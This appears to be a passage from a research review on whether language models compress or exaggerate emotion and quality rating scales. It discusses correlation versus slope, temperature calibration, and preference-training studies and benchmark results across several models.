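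Most of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence. With 20 labels on beauty product reviews, correcting only the temperature cut a Qwen model's log loss from 2.05 to 0.77, and the full method cut it to 0.60. The other corrections are also evidence against a general tendency to compress scores toward the middle of the scale. The model's scores were shifted below the Amazon ratings, and they were more extreme than the human labels for the video transcripts.

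The correction works only with models whose probabilities are available, and it can't restore a distinction that the model failed to make. If a mildly pleased review and an ecstatic one produce the same probabilities, they get the same corrected rating.

### Why a high correlation can hide compression

Suppose a model's scores for texts with gold scores of 0, 5 and 10 are 3.7, 5 and 6.3. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the scores lie on a straight line, but the model has lost about three-quarters of the intensity. The slope of that line, 0.26, reveals the problem. The two measures are related by

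$$\text{slope} = \text{correlation} \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the gold scores}}$$

so a model can have a high correlation and a low slope if its scores are bunched together.

Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, found this combination when they asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B to write replies with a given valence (pleasantness) between −1 and +1. A separate model measured the valence of the replies. The correlation between requested and measured valence was 0.94, but the slope was only 0.26. Replies to requests for +1 averaged about 0.19. Regression to the mean can't explain a slope this low, because at that correlation it would only lower the slope to about 0.88.

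Tests of rating have the same limitation. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, report correlations of around 0.9 between GPT-4o and people on many emotion scales. These correlations are good evidence that GPT-4o put the words and pictures in nearly the right order, but they could be just as high if it had rated every strong emotion too weakly. They also found that GPT-4o's repeated ratings of an item varied less than different people's ratings of it, but this shows that GPT-4o was consistent, not that it compressed the scale.

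In the data from Licht and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B ranked the campaign advertisements almost equally well when given no examples, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. But Llama's error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 compared with 0.13, and its scores were bunched near both ends of the scale. A model that exaggerates can therefore also have a high rank correlation.

### Too few extreme examples to learn from

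Kim and Khalid think their model expressed emotion too weakly because its training contained almost nothing extreme. They used direct preference optimization, in which the original model writes several candidate replies to each request, a measuring model scores them, and training makes the replies closer to the request more likely. But even the most extreme candidate for a request was, on average, only about 0.22 from neutral in valence, and training can't teach a model to prefer a furious reply if none of the candidates is furious. Most requests were also near neutral, because they came from a collection of ordinary texts.

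They then spread the requests evenly over the whole range, which raised the slope from 0.26 to 0.33. Sampling more candidates and making them more varied raised it to 0.40. Another model, Qwen3-8B, reached 0.44 with the same changes. For arousal, meaning how agitated a feeling is, Llama's slope hardly changed from 0.13, and its candidates were still mild.

These results fit the explanation, but the evidence has gaps. The last step changed both the number of candidates and how varied they were, so it's unclear which mattered. No people read the replies. The measuring model was trained on a mostly neutral collection, so it may underrate strong feelings. If it does, even a perfect writer would get a slope below 1. A second measuring model gave similar results, but the study used only one collection, so the second model may share this fault.

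An earlier study, *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues, 2025), found a similar weakness in models without this special training. The researchers gave twelve open models a character and a mood to act out. The replies tended to drift towards neutral, especially when the requested mood was extreme. In longer conversations between two characters, those told to feel negative often scored more than two points too positive on the researchers' scale. In one of these conversations, a character meant to be very unhappy opened by predicting disaster but soon called the thrill of the unknown "exhilarating".

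Both studies concern writing rather than rating. A model that won't write a furious review may still recognise one easily. GPT-4.1, for example, guessed 10 for most of the fans who had given a 10. The training explanation could still apply to rating if models rarely saw extreme scores during training, but neither study tested that. A direct test would be to make the same changes to a model's training and check whether it then also rated strong reviews further from the middle.

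### Models that use the ends

Some of the clearest evidence of compression comes from ratings of pictures and videos. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet tended to turn 0s into 1s and 5s into 4s when scoring patients' drawings of clocks. GPT-5 still did this when given thirty scored examples. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models predicted how engaging people would find short videos. Qwen 3 Omni's predictions clustered near the midpoint, while Gemini 3 Flash's were too low overall but matched the order of people's ratings better.

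In *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Overall, the models' ratings were higher than the human reviewers' and varied less. DeepSeek-V3 gave a very large share of its papers an 8, so its most common rating was high rather than central. Adding GPT-5's ratings to the human reviewers' slightly raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.34 to 0.36 for one conference and from 0.24 to 0.26 for the other. Adding DeepSeek-V3's ratings instead lowered it to 0.14 and 0.12.

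When Jo and colleagues tested models on movie reviews, the models used the middle third of the scale somewhat less than people did. Part of this difference arises because each human score is an average over 20 raters. If half of them give a review +3 and the other half −1, the average is +1, a mild score that none of them chose. A model that gives a single opinion will look extreme next to such averages, even if it is no more extreme than a typical person. The human labels for the video transcripts in the CORDIAL tests are averages too, so averaging may have made the Qwen model's exaggeration look worse than it was.

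Amin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were particularly good at identifying extremely negative emotions. They think this is probably because OpenAI's safety training would have exposed the models to plenty of threats, abuse and distress. If so, training may make a model better at one end of the scale and not the other. But their main examples are detecting stress and toxic comments, where the model only chose between two labels. A model could recognise every abusive comment and still rate the worst one 2 out of 10 when people would rate it 0.
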